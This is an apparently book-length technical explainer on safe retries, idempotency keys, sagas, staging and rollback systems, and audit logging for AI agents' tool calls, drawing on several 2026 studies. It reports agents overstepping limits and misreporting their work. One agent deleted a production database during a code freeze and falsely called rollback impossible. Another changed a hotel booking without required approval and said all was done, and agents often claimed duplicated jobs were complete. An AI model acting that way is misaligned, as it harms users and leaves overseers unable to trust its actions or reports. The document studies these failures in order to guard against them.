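Verify-before-retry puts such a checker between a failure and the next attempt. The version that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues published takes an action, a checker, an idempotency key and a limit *N*, and works as follows:

1. Carry out the action, with the key attached.
2. Go through steps 3 to 5 up to *N* times.
3. Read the response. If it is a success, return "success". If it is a definite failure, return "failure".
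4. If the response is ambiguous, such as a timeout, wait a while and run the checker.
5. If the verdict is "true", return "success". If it is "unknown", start the next round. If it is "false", carry out the action again with the same key.
6. When the rounds run out, return "failure".

In their experiment, the researchers allowed one retry, so *N* = 1. Suppose Ana's message was lost. The harness sends the request, gets a timeout, waits, and gets the verdict "false". It sends the request again, and this time the mail server sends the message and returns "OK". But the only round is over, so the harness returns "failure" without reading the "OK". The agent may then call the tool again. With a higher limit, the same problem occurs on the last retry.

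An "unknown" verdict in the last round also ends in "failure", even though no one has confirmed that the action failed. The program the researchers ran may have handled these cases better than the printed version.

The loop also runs the checker only after an ambiguous response. If the server creates half of Ana's account and returns "OK", the loop returns "success" at step 3, so it misses the partial success that the same paper warns about. A harness can fix these problems by running the checker after every response, including the last one, and by returning "unknown" as a separate result.

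### Requests that are merely slow

Even the repaired loop can produce duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that if the tool accepts no idempotency key, no amount of checking can rule out a duplicate caused by a slow request.

Suppose a request times out at time *t*₀, and the harness always finishes the job within a time *T* after that. If the request was lost, the harness has to retry by *t*₀ + *T*. Now suppose the request was only slow, and the server carries it out at *t*₀ + δ. Let λ be the time a change takes to appear in the records. If δ > *T* + λ, every check before the retry gives the same result as it would for a lost request, so the harness retries and the action happens twice. For example, if the harness always retries within one minute and emails take two minutes to appear in the mail log, any email that the server first sends more than three minutes after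 the timeout will be sent twice.

The proof has one exception. If the server never takes longer than some known time Δ, the harness can wait for Δ + λ before it checks. Li tested this in Limbo, a benchmark of six simulated services with a ledger of everything each service actually does. When every slow request took 90 seconds, a harness that allowed for delays of up to 60 seconds got each action to happen exactly once in 43% of runs, and one that allowed for 120 seconds did so in 99%. But few real services publish such a limit. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that allowed for an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

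### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key lets the harness repeat a request without finding out what happened to the first one. The harness attaches a key, such as `welcome-4127`, to the request, and the server stores it with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result instead of repeating the action, so the harness can retry until it receives a reply. Li proves that this gives exactly one effect, even if the original request is still in progress, provided that the server carries out the request for each key at most once and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. With keys on every write, the runs with delays of up to two hours succeeded 92% of the time and took less than a minute on average.

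This protection works only if the first attempt carries the key, because adding one to the retry can't protect an earlier request that had none. The retry must have the same key and content, and it must arrive before the server deletes the key, which happens after 24 hours under the rules in *RetryBench*. Limbo's billing service, which follows the payment company Stripe, rejects a known key if the content has changed. If a model rewords Ana's message for the retry, a service with a similar rule could reject it, so the harness should save the original request and resend it unchanged.

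Most of the remaining failures in Limbo came from missing idempotency keys. None of the 432 retries of slow requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those retries produced a duplicate. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and the action happened twice each time.

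The key formula in *Verified Tool Calls* could cause the same problem. It is

*k* = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket),

where a time bucket is an interval on the clock, such as five minutes. If the harness calculates the key again for each attempt, a request at 12:04:58 and its retry at 12:05:03 get different keys, and the server accepts both. The printed loop avoids this by keeping one key, but only within a single call. If it returns "failure" and the agent calls the tool again, the harness may calculate a new one. The formula can also fail in the opposite direction. If a customer buys two identical coffees within five minutes, both charges get the same key, and the server makes only one of them.

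It is safer to create the key when the job begins, base it on the job (here, Ana's sign-up) and store it before the first attempt. The harness should do this, because a model can pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a request that had timed out, its valid key and a second, useless key. The model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when they labeled the useless one "Alternative key string". When they labeled it "Candidate recovery key", the model used the valid key in 10 decisions, used the useless one in 11 and left the request unresolved in 19. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose the valid key every time.

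### The "Verified Tool Calls" experiment

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks, the customer activation already described and the recording of an invoice. The agent ran on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model from Google. At the highest of three fault levels, the chance of a timeout after dispatch was 35%, of delayed visibility 25%, of partial success 15% and of a conflict 10%. The researchers ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs:

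| Task and fault level | Success, retry only | Success, verified | Duplicates, retry only | Duplicates, verified | *p* (duplicates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
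| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The paper's summary describes the drop in duplicates as significant in every setting, but two of the six *p*-values are above the usual threshold of 0.05. The method probably helped in those two settings too, since duplicates fell in all six. The two values are probably high because the samples are small, as 20% of 25 runs is only five.

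The success rates are harder to interpret. At the high fault level, all 25 verified customer runs counted as successes even though five contained a duplicate, so "success" can't have required every effect to happen only once. If it had, the verified agent would have scored 80% and the other agent at most 28%, a bigger gap than the published one.

However, the baseline was unusually weak. Its prompt told the agent to retry failed calls without checking anything and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment is good evidence against blind retries, but it doesn't show how much the method would help an agent that already checks before retrying.

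The researchers also ran a separate comparison on the customer task at the medium fault level, to find out which part of the method mattered:

| Version | Success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Check, never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 72% | 28% |

Checking without retrying did eight points better than the full method, though the difference may be chance. Retrying may not have helped because none of the four faults is a request that never reached the server, which is when a retry helps most. The two figures in each row add up to 100%, so any run with a duplicate seems to have been counted as a failure. The middle version still produced duplicates although its wrapper never retried, perhaps because the model repeated the call itself after the wrapper reported a failure.

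### Stronger models

Better models often check without being forced to. In Limbo, Li gave nine recent models tasks that ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. When the reply to a successful action was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. A verify-before-retry wrapper modeled on the one in *Verified Tool Calls* therefore changed little. The share of faulty runs in which everything happened exactly once stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5 and fell from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol. It rose from 59% to 62% for the weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

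Li also built a fuller guard, which attached keys where a tool accepted them, checked again once the log should have caught up, and blocked repeats that it could not verify. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate, averaged over four models:

| Setup | Reply lost | Misleading server error | Half-finished batch | Slow request | Request delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 9% | 21% | 25% | 61% | 74% |
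| Ordinary tools and guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Keys on every write | 4% | 6% | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| Keys on every write and guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The guard eliminated duplicates from the first three faults, where the records show what happened. It didn't help with the other two, because a slow request isn't in the records yet when the agent checks, and when the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets an ordinary success and has no reason to check. Only keys made a large difference for those two faults, and agents attached a key in 98% of runs when every tool accepted them. In the ordinary version, only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed a key accepted one, and Li suspects that many real services do worse.

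Many software libraries automatically resend a request that times out. In Limbo, such retries cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because they repeated the action before the model received any error. A firm should switch them off for any action without an idempotency key. It also can't count on the agent to mention a duplicate, since the agent reported the job as completed in 90% of the runs that produced one.

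### Valid calls that leave the wrong records

Even when no timeout warns of a problem, an agent can make only valid calls, get normal responses and still leave the wrong records. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) introduces ThinkingBox, the Microsoft test environment that grades an agent by those records. Li and colleagues (a different Li) used it to run the 507 office tasks 20 times per model. In one example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveler asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

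Li and colleagues labelled each failed run with its main fault. On average across 14 models, 10.3% of failures were wrong updates, in which a call that changed data succeeded but left the data in a state that didn't meet the task. The share was 27.8% for o3-pro, a model from 2025, and about 2% for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Since o3-pro also failed much more often, wrong updates were the main fault in about 22% of all its runs, compared with less than 1% for the newer two. These figures may undercount wrong updates, because a run with both a tool error and a wrong update got only one label. Most failures (79.9%) were labelled as tool use, meaning the agent failed to recover from an error or an unsuccessful lookup and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked.

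In a later Microsoft post, *ThinkingBox* (2026), a traveler wants to swap a suite for a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 runs, the open model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, closed the support ticket and told the traveler that everything was done. Checking whether the calls took effect before retrying them would not have helped, because they had worked. A postcondition that checked only whether the booking now had a deluxe room would also have passed. To catch the error, the postcondition would also have to require a record of approval from before the change.

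ThinkingBox catches such cases because its tests compare the whole database with the expected one. That is possible only because the tester knows the starting state and nobody but the agent can change the database. Other staff add customers to the small firm's live database all day, so the firm has to check particular records instead and list what the agent should have left alone.

Microsoft also used the same check to train Qwen3.8-27B, rewarding it for leaving the right records. After 50 training steps on other tasks, the model left the hotel booking alone in all 20 runs. It passed 107 of the 507 benchmark tasks every time, up from 38 before training, so most tasks still needed a check.

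### Who writes the postconditions

As Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge, software can't derive a postcondition from the tool call alone. Someone has to know what the action was for, so the team wrote its postconditions by hand. But their invoice check still compares the stored amount with the amount in the agent's own call. If the model misreads a $90 invoice as $900, the database row matches the call and the check passes. The expected amount has to come from the invoice, just as Ana's address has to come from her sign-up form.

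A model could write postconditions too, but if the agent that acts also writes the check, the same misunderstanding may affect both. It would be safer to have a model draft one postcondition for each type of action, a person review it, and ordinary code run it every time. The firm can test the draft on known cases, such as a correct sign-up, an account with a blank status and a customer with two messages. Li and colleagues similarly ran each of their tasks and removed those with ambiguous goals, outcomes that nobody could verify, or checks that required one particular sequence of calls.

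Models are more useful as judges when the question is narrow. In the quiet-room task, code compares the records, and a model decides only whether the agent told the traveler that the room was subject to availability, a statement the agent could have phrased in many ways. Only 30 of the 507 tasks need this kind of judgment. Kaynar and colleagues had little success with a model that judged whole answers.

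### When the check shares the tool's faults

Even a well-written check can fail or read bad data if it relies on the same server as the action it checks. If `send_message` and the tool for searching sent mail share a server, an outage stops both. A fault in the server's records could also make an unsent message look sent, and a dishonest owner can make the server return false results. A better check uses a separate source of evidence, such as the mail provider's delivery log or, for a payment, the bank's records.

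Out-of-date records can be worse than none. When a reply got lost in Limbo and the agent checked before retrying, duplicates followed in 0.8% of runs if the records were current and in 13.4% if they lagged. Over a wider set of faults, the strongest models duplicated 31% of actions with lagging records, but only 13% of those with no records to check. Without a way to check, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases. (Limbo's operator always knew the answer, which a real one might not.)

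Telling a model that a check will happen can also make it less careful. When Li's guard notified GPT-6 Sol that the guard would check before any identical retry, the model asked the operator in 3% of runs with a slow request, down from 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

Without trustworthy evidence, the verdict has to stay "unknown", and the firm should decide in advance what the harness does next. The firm might prefer sending no welcome message to sending two, but two fire alarms are better than none. For a card charge, the harness should stop and ask a person who can look at the account.

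## Holding actions back and undoing them

A check can show whether one action took effect, but most jobs consist of several actions that only make sense together. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then finds that no rental car is available, the traveler may want neither booking, even though both succeeded. The harness can hold actions back until the whole job looks right, or let them happen and undo them if the job fails. Each approach works only for some actions.

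### All or nothing

Databases solved this problem for their own records decades ago with the transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Suppose a bank moves $100 between two accounts. The database writes both changes to a log before it updates the balances. If the power fails after the first account has lost $100, the database reads the log when it restarts and either finishes the transfer or restores the old balance. It also locks or hides the two records until the transfer is finished or undone, so nobody can act on a partial result.

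Several databases can share a transaction through a protocol called two-phase commit. A coordinator first sends each database a request to prepare. A prepared database guarantees that it can make its change and keeps the records locked. Once every database has confirmed that it is prepared, the coordinator sends the command to make the changes.

Most of the services that agents use have no such "prepare" step. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that mail servers and ordinary web services don't offer one, and that software built on top of them can't add it. Locks are also a problem. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) notes that long transactions can slow a system down severely. A bank transfer takes milliseconds, but an agent may take minutes, or wait overnight for a customer's answer, and no airline will lock a seat for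 that long while the agent chooses a hotel.

### Sagas

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for jobs that are too long for one transaction. A saga is a chain of short steps that each take effect at once, and each step comes with its own compensation, a second action that offsets it. If the steps are T₁, T₂ and T₃, with compensations C₁ and C₂ for the first two, a run in which the third step fails goes

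T₁, T₂, T₃ (fails), C₂, C₁.

For the trip, the harness books the flight and then the hotel, fails to get a car, and cancels the hotel and then the flight. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, if it had created an account for Ana and then charged her card, deleting the account first might leave it unable to find the charge it has to refund.

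A saga gives weaker guarantees than a transaction. The hotel room was still booked for a few minutes before the saga cancelled it, so another guest may have gone elsewhere, and the hotel may keep a cancellation fee. *Mnemosyne* (2026) therefore distinguishes an undo, which exactly reverses an action, from a compensation, which only brings things back within acceptable limits. It also warns that restoring a checkpoint (a saved copy of an earlier state) doesn't reverse effects outside the system. For example, if an agent is restored to its state of ten minutes ago, it loses its record of any email it has sent since, but the recipient still has the email. According to *POLAR* (2026), researchers in planning and machine learning have also come to treat reversibility as a matter of degree.

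### Cordon, step by step

Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built, tries to avoid compensation by keeping effects from happening until it has checked the whole task. In their main example, an agent has to diagnose an outage and tell the engineers on call. The application's logs happen to contain an API key, a password that programs use. The task goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the logs. Reading changes nothing, so the call runs immediately, and Cordon gives the result an identifier.
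2. The agent runs commands to summarize the failures. They run in a temporary copy of the working folder, with no network access by default. Cordon records that the summary came from the logs.
3. The agent writes a note on how to fix the fault. The note goes into a shadow copy of the files, where the agent can read it back but nobody else can.
4. The agent sends a message to the team's channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. Cordon puts the message in an outbox, along with its destination, its links to earlier results and an idempotency key.
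5. Cordon checks everything together: the files, the waiting message, where each came from, and what the agent has authority to do.
6. If the task passes, Cordon copies the approved files into the real folder and releases the message. Otherwise it discards the shadow copy and cancels the message.

The rule for releasing a task *T* is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

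Cordon may release a task only if the task satisfies the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy (together, *C*), none of its outgoing effects (*E*) has left yet, and all its local writes (*W*) and deletions (*D*) can still be reversed.

Checking each call separately would miss the leak in this example. An agent diagnosing an outage has to read the logs, summarizing them is routine, and the team expects a message. A filter on outgoing messages could search for the key's exact characters, but it might miss a key that the agent had encoded or split up. Cordon instead follows the recorded path

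log → summary → Slack message,

and blocks the message if the path starts at a secret and ends somewhere that isn't authorized to receive it. In the terms of the indistinguishability argument, the record gives Cordon a view in which the leaking run and an innocent one differ. The rule is strict, because it also counts a summary as derived from a secret when the key itself no longer appears in it. A perfectly harmless message could therefore be blocked or sent to a person for approval.

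Cordon also has to recover from its own crashes. Before it releases files or messages, it records which ones it is about to release. After a crash, it compares that list with what it finds, then finishes copying the files or rolls them back. If the crash interrupted a command, Cordon can't determine how far the command got, so a person has to check. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

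### How well Cordon worked

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which they wrote themselves by combining nine types of existing defense with five types of risk. In one, a routine-looking helper command also added data to a sensitive login configuration. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted far too many files.

Without protection, the agent committed a violation in all 45 workflows. The existing defenses stopped 14 of the violations before release, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The comparison favors Cordon, because its makers chose risks that become apparent only across several steps and wrote their own versions of the competing defenses. Each workflow also seems to have faced only one type of defense, so 14 isn't the number that all nine defenses would stop together.

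The results on ordinary tasks matter just as much, because a system that blocked every task would also have stopped all 45. On a subset of τ-bench, the agent got 90.0% of tasks right with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it got 100% either way. The researchers treat the τ-bench difference as noise, which seems right, since one task in a set of 40 would account for it. These results suggest that Cordon rarely interferes with ordinary work, at least on tasks like these.

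For rollback, the researchers used five scripted failures, each run three times with no language model involved. They compared Cordon with commands from Git, the version-control system that programmers use to restore earlier files:

| Method | Median rollback time | Median leftover differences | Runs that could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
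| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Restoring and resetting with Git left behind untracked files, and even a full cleanup didn't restore changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback is more impressive for its completeness than its speed. It can discard changes in 4 milliseconds because it makes a copy beforehand, which takes longer for larger folders. Running the failed step, rolling it back and checking that work could resume took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 to 111 with Git. None of these times includes undoing anything outside the computer.

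In the risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds if somebody approved every flagged action and 23.6 seconds if they rejected them all. Rejecting the actions saved time because it ended the bad runs early, so a firm can't expect that saving on ordinary tasks.

### When a later step needs a real response

When a harness stages an action instead of running it, the agent doesn't get a real response. Suppose an outside company holds a small firm's accounts, and the harness stages a call to `create_account`. The agent receives "queued" instead of "Account 4127 created". Its next call needs the account number, and the model may make one up.

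If the agent only has to copy the number into the message, the harness can supply a placeholder and fill in the real number on release. This doesn't work if the agent has to make a decision based on the response. For example, a bank may decline a card charge, and the agent should then ask Ana for another card. But while the charge is held in the outbox, the agent learns only that the charge is waiting, so it carries on and the whole task passes the check. If the bank then declines the charge, the agent has already finished, and somebody else has to fix an error that the agent could have handled.

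The firm could split the job in two, releasing the account and the charge before the agent starts on the message. Each part would then be all or nothing, but the first could still take effect without the second. Some services also offer a hold, such as reserving a hotel room until a deadline. The agent gets a real response from the service, and the harness confirms or cancels the hold later. A hold comes closest to a database's "prepare" step, but only the service can provide it.

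Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix to treat each kind of action differently. When an agent books a holiday, Atomix makes the reservations immediately, so that the agent receives real confirmations, and cancels them if the job fails. It holds back the confirmation email and gives the agent only a notice that the email is queued. This division is sensible because later steps often depend on a booking reference but rarely on the mail server's response. The drawback is that other people can see the reservations before the job is final, and cancelling them may cost money.

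The researchers tested this with jobs that the harness had to call off for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or a veto from the final check. They ran each reason 100 times and counted the emails that went out anyway:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and running again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

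All the methods still sent the 500 emails that should have gone out. The saga did badly because a compensating action cannot unsend an email. Two other methods that held emails back also scored zero, so the benefit comes from holding emails back rather than from anything specific to Atomix.

Restoring a checkpoint did much better in a separate test of whether an agent could finish customer-service tasks when 30% of its tool calls failed. The agent completed 16 of 30 tasks cleanly with this method, 17 with Atomix and 2 with the saga. A method can therefore help an agent finish tasks without stopping it from sending emails that can't be taken back.

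As the last row of the table shows, Atomix holds an email only if somebody has classified the email tool as irreversible. The firm can classify its own tools, but for tools on an outside server it may have little information besides MCP's unreliable labels. Treating every unclassified tool as irreversible would be safer, but the agent would get many "queued" notices and few real answers.

Even if Atomix holds every outgoing action until the end, some can go out while others fail, because it has to release them one at a time. If the mail server fails after the first of three emails, only the first has gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues have the harness retry a limited number of times, then stop and report what went out. Waiting can also do harm. The Slack message in Cordon's example is about an outage, and the engineers may need it before the agent has finished writing its note.

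### Who supplies the undo action

If an action has to happen early, the system needs a way to compensate for it. Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, logs the agent's tool calls and looks up the matching undo action when one is needed. The developer can specify that `cancel_flight` undoes `book_flight`, or the tool's maker can add this to the tool's MCP entry with a new label, `x-compensation-tool`. If neither has done so, a language model guesses the undo action from the available tools. A model also works out the inputs, such as which booking reference to cancel, unless the developer has specified them.

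When a call fails, RAC retries it if the problem looks temporary, then uses a model to find another tool that could do the job. If that also fails, RAC undoes everything in reverse order and reports what it has done to the agent, so the agent doesn't have to manage the recovery.

An undo action can fail too. In the published procedure, RAC then reports an error to the user and ends the rollback, which leaves the earlier steps in place. For example, if the car is unavailable and the hotel refuses the cancellation, RAC never tries to cancel the flight. It would be better to try the remaining undo actions that don't depend on the failed one, and then report which steps are still in place.

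More worryingly, RAC assumes that tools with no known undo action have no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this as a simplification, since an agent that stopped whenever it couldn't undo printing a line of text would be useless. But this assumption also puts `send_message` in the same category as printing text. Tools without an undo action include both the most harmless and the most dangerous, so a harness needs some other way to distinguish them.

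With RAC, the same agent's success rate on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench rose from 82% to 97% for airline, from 90% to 100% for retail and from 45% to 99% for telecom. These figures count properly handing a request to a person as a success, so the agent may have completed fewer tasks itself than they suggest.

The "Grand Rollback" test bears most directly on undoing. The agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so it must cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and the ordinary agent in none. With GPT-5.4, a more capable model, both failed in all three runs. These failures show that RAC doesn't guarantee a clean rollback when a model chooses the undo actions, though three runs are too few to show that the stronger model is worse at this.

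*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) uses "transaction" for something smaller, a single step in which an agent explores data, runs code and has the result checked. If a step fails the check, the system discards the step's files and text so they don't affect later steps, then tries again up to twice. No one has to supply an undo action because the failed work never becomes part of the record.

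The paper's tests measured the quality of data analysis. On the 104 tasks of KramaBench, the system scored 74.6%, while Claude Code with the same underlying model scored 64.0%. In one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed steps stayed in the files and the agent's memory. So discarding failed work is useful even when the actions aren't dangerous. The paper also calls for automatic compensation of effects outside the agent's own files, but the experiments didn't test it.

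| System | Source of the undo action | If undoing fails | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | None needed for local files, as it discards the shadow copy | A person reviews the unclear cases | Violations stopped, and rollback of local files |
| RAC | The developer, the tool's maker or a model | It reports an error and ends the rollback | Task success, time and cost when tools fail |
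| Agentic Transaction | None needed, as it discards the failed step | Not tested for outside effects | Quality and consistency of data analysis |

Research on undoing agents' actions is scarce. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only correct the agent's own memory or back out of a half-finished workflow. Ding and colleagues say that undoing an effect such as a payment is rarer still.

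### An agent that was wrong about rollback

Rollback is also of little use if people don't know they have it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his production database, which held the live data, during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes his July 19 post, in which he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but that "the rollback did work". The accounts differ on how he recovered the data, but in both the agent was wrong. The technology news site The Stack quoted a description of the rollback feature as covering "any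 database changes".

Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about its recovery options. Either way, the agent was the wrong source, because ordinary code can list the backups and their dates without involving a model. The opposite mistake, treating a database as recoverable when it isn't, would be worse because the agent would have less reason to avoid deleting it.

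Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune reports that the company improved its rollback system, added a mode in which the agent can only plan, and began automatically separating development databases from production ones. The separation is probably the most valuable change, because an agent that can reach only a development copy can't delete the live data.

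### What nobody can undo

Some effects remain whatever the harness does next. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, give the last three of these examples:

| Effect | What a second action can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A secret posted in a chat | Delete the message and replace the key | Whatever somebody did with the key before then |
| A customer's details sent to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete them | The stranger may keep them |
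| An email that somebody has read | Send a correction | The reader knows what it said |
| A price that competitors have reacted to | Change the price back | The competitors' own changes |
| A forfeited deposit | Ask for it back | The loss, unless the other party agrees |

Disclosure is the clearest case of an action that can't be undone. A leaked key stops working once the firm replaces it, but the firm can't give Ana a new date of birth. Staging can't protect her details once an outside tool has received them, even through a "read-only" call.

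Bhatia and Neuman also suggest that easy undoing could make people careless. Developers may let an agent guess more often instead of asking the user, and this habit could spread to actions that nobody can reverse. They present this as a hypothesis and haven't measured it. They propose counting every rollback against the agent that caused it, even if it worked, much as airlines record near misses.

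Stopping a job can cause an irreversible loss. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a user's agent pays a holding deposit on an apartment, and then the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the job, which protects the user's data but loses the deposit because the application was never completed. A person might have negotiated, or decided that the apartment was worth the intrusion. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should let the user make that choice before it stops the job.

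A harness can often avoid such losses by leaving the irreversible step until last. The agent could collect the letting agency's requirements first and pay the deposit only after the user has accepted them. But agencies often start their checks only after they have received the deposit and taken the apartment off the market, so someone has to risk losing the money before anyone knows what the agency will ask for.

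## Recording tool calls and replaying them

Before anyone can refund a charge or cancel a booking, they have to know that the agent made it. Suppose Ana Ruiz complains in March about two welcome messages she received in January. The model has no memory of the run, so the small firm can only find out what happened from what its software recorded at the time.

### One log entry

The firm's harness could write an entry like this one for each tool call:

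| Field | Value for Ana's message | Why the firm needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the run | Entry 5 of run `signup-5081`, parent entry 1 | To connect the call with what came before it |
| Who asked | Sign-up form → sign-up agent | To find the request behind the call |
| Model and harness | `example-model-2026-11-04`, harness 3.2 | To know which software chose the call |
| Tool | `send_message` 2.4.1, hash of its description | To notice if the tool has changed since |
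| Inputs | Ana's address, account 4127, text of the message, key `welcome-4127` | To see exactly what the agent requested |
| Response | "OK", `isError` false | To know what the agent had to go on |
| Time | Sent 09:14:03.120, answered 09:14:03.870 (UTC) | To match the call with other companies' logs |
| Permission | Allowed by rule 12 of policy version 8, no person asked | To find out why nothing stopped the call |
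| Effect | Message `m-90233` in the provider's delivery log | To match the call with one particular message |

The log needs to record more than one name under "who asked". *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that authority often passes along a chain, from a person to a planning agent and then to a second agent that calls the tool. Existing authorization systems typically keep only the most recent caller. If the log did the same, every entry would name only the second agent, and the firm couldn't trace an action back to a person.

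The version fields matter because any of these parts may have changed by March. *PACE* (2026) describes a system for controlling agents' tool calls that stores a longer list, including the revision of the data and a hash of the policy settings. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends keeping both the model settings the developer requested and the ones the software sent to the provider.

If the log records the policy version and the facts behind each decision, the firm can also test new rules on old calls. *Faramesh* (2026) describes how a system can re-evaluate past permission decisions under a different policy without running the model or repeating any action. For example, the firm could draft a rule that allows only one welcome message per customer and apply it to January's log to see which calls the rule would have blocked.

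The effect field is the hardest to fill in, because the mail server returns only "OK". The harness has to look up the message's identifier in the provider's delivery log, the same kind of separate check it needs before a retry. Without an identifier, the firm would have two messages and two log entries but no proof of which call produced which message.

### Linking entries into a trace

A trace is the ordered record of a whole run. Ana's sign-up produces six entries, shown here with the names that OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, suggests for them:

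1. `invoke_agent`: the whole run, from the sign-up notice to the end
2. `chat`: the model requests the account
3. `execute_tool create_account`
4. `chat`: the model requests the message
5. `execute_tool send_message`
6. `chat`: the model writes that the job is done

All six entries share one trace identifier, and entries 2 to 6 have entry 1 as their parent. Timestamps alone wouldn't separate the entries of two customers who sign up at the same moment. If the harness passes the trace identifier with a request, the database server can add its own entries to the trace, with entry 3 as their parent.

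OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI mostly standardize names, so that one company's software can read another's traces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the name of a model call's span, or timed entry in a trace, as the operation followed by the model's name. Axiom, a company that stores logs, lists in its documentation the naming pattern for tool calls and the standard identifiers for an agent and a conversation. OpenTelemetry also has a common format for the message history, which gives each tool call its own identifier.

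The conventions are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.39 added conventions for MCP and version 1.41 required the tool's name in the title of a tool entry, but both the generative AI and the MCP conventions still had the status "Development" in May 2026. An earlier version had replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for one name will miss entries that use the other. Recording a tool's inputs and results is optional, so a trace can follow the conventions and still leave out what the agent sent to Ana. The standard names and identifiers also don't cover who approved a call or which message it produced, so the firm would need its own fields for those.

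MCP doesn't fill the gap. Its documentation advises clients to log tool use for auditing, but the protocol has no built-in audit trail that both sides must keep. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *MCP-38*, a catalog of threats to MCP systems, that the protocol doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically and doesn't guarantee the integrity of their content. The version number in the firm's log is therefore only what the server reported. They also note that most monitoring systems never receive tool descriptions, which is a good reason to keep at least a hash of the description with every call.

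### Where to record

The harness is only one of five places where the firm could get a record:

| Source | What it covers | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The reasons the model gives | Whatever the model omits or gets wrong | The model, or anyone whose text influences it |
| The harness | Every call it carries out, with exact inputs and responses | What a tool does after receiving the call | The firm's developers, or the agent if it can write to the log |
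| A gateway | Every call that passes through it, from any agent | Calls that take another route, and effects on remote computers | The gateway's administrators |
| The operating system | Files, programs and network connections on the firm's own computers | The purpose of an action, the contents of encrypted traffic, and remote computers | Administrators, or a program that has gained their powers |
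| The remote service | Changes to its own data, such as delivered messages | The agent's reasons, and anything the owner doesn't log or share | The service's owner |

The agent's own account is the weakest evidence of what happened, as the email with the missing staff handbook showed, but it can still help explain why the model chose a call.

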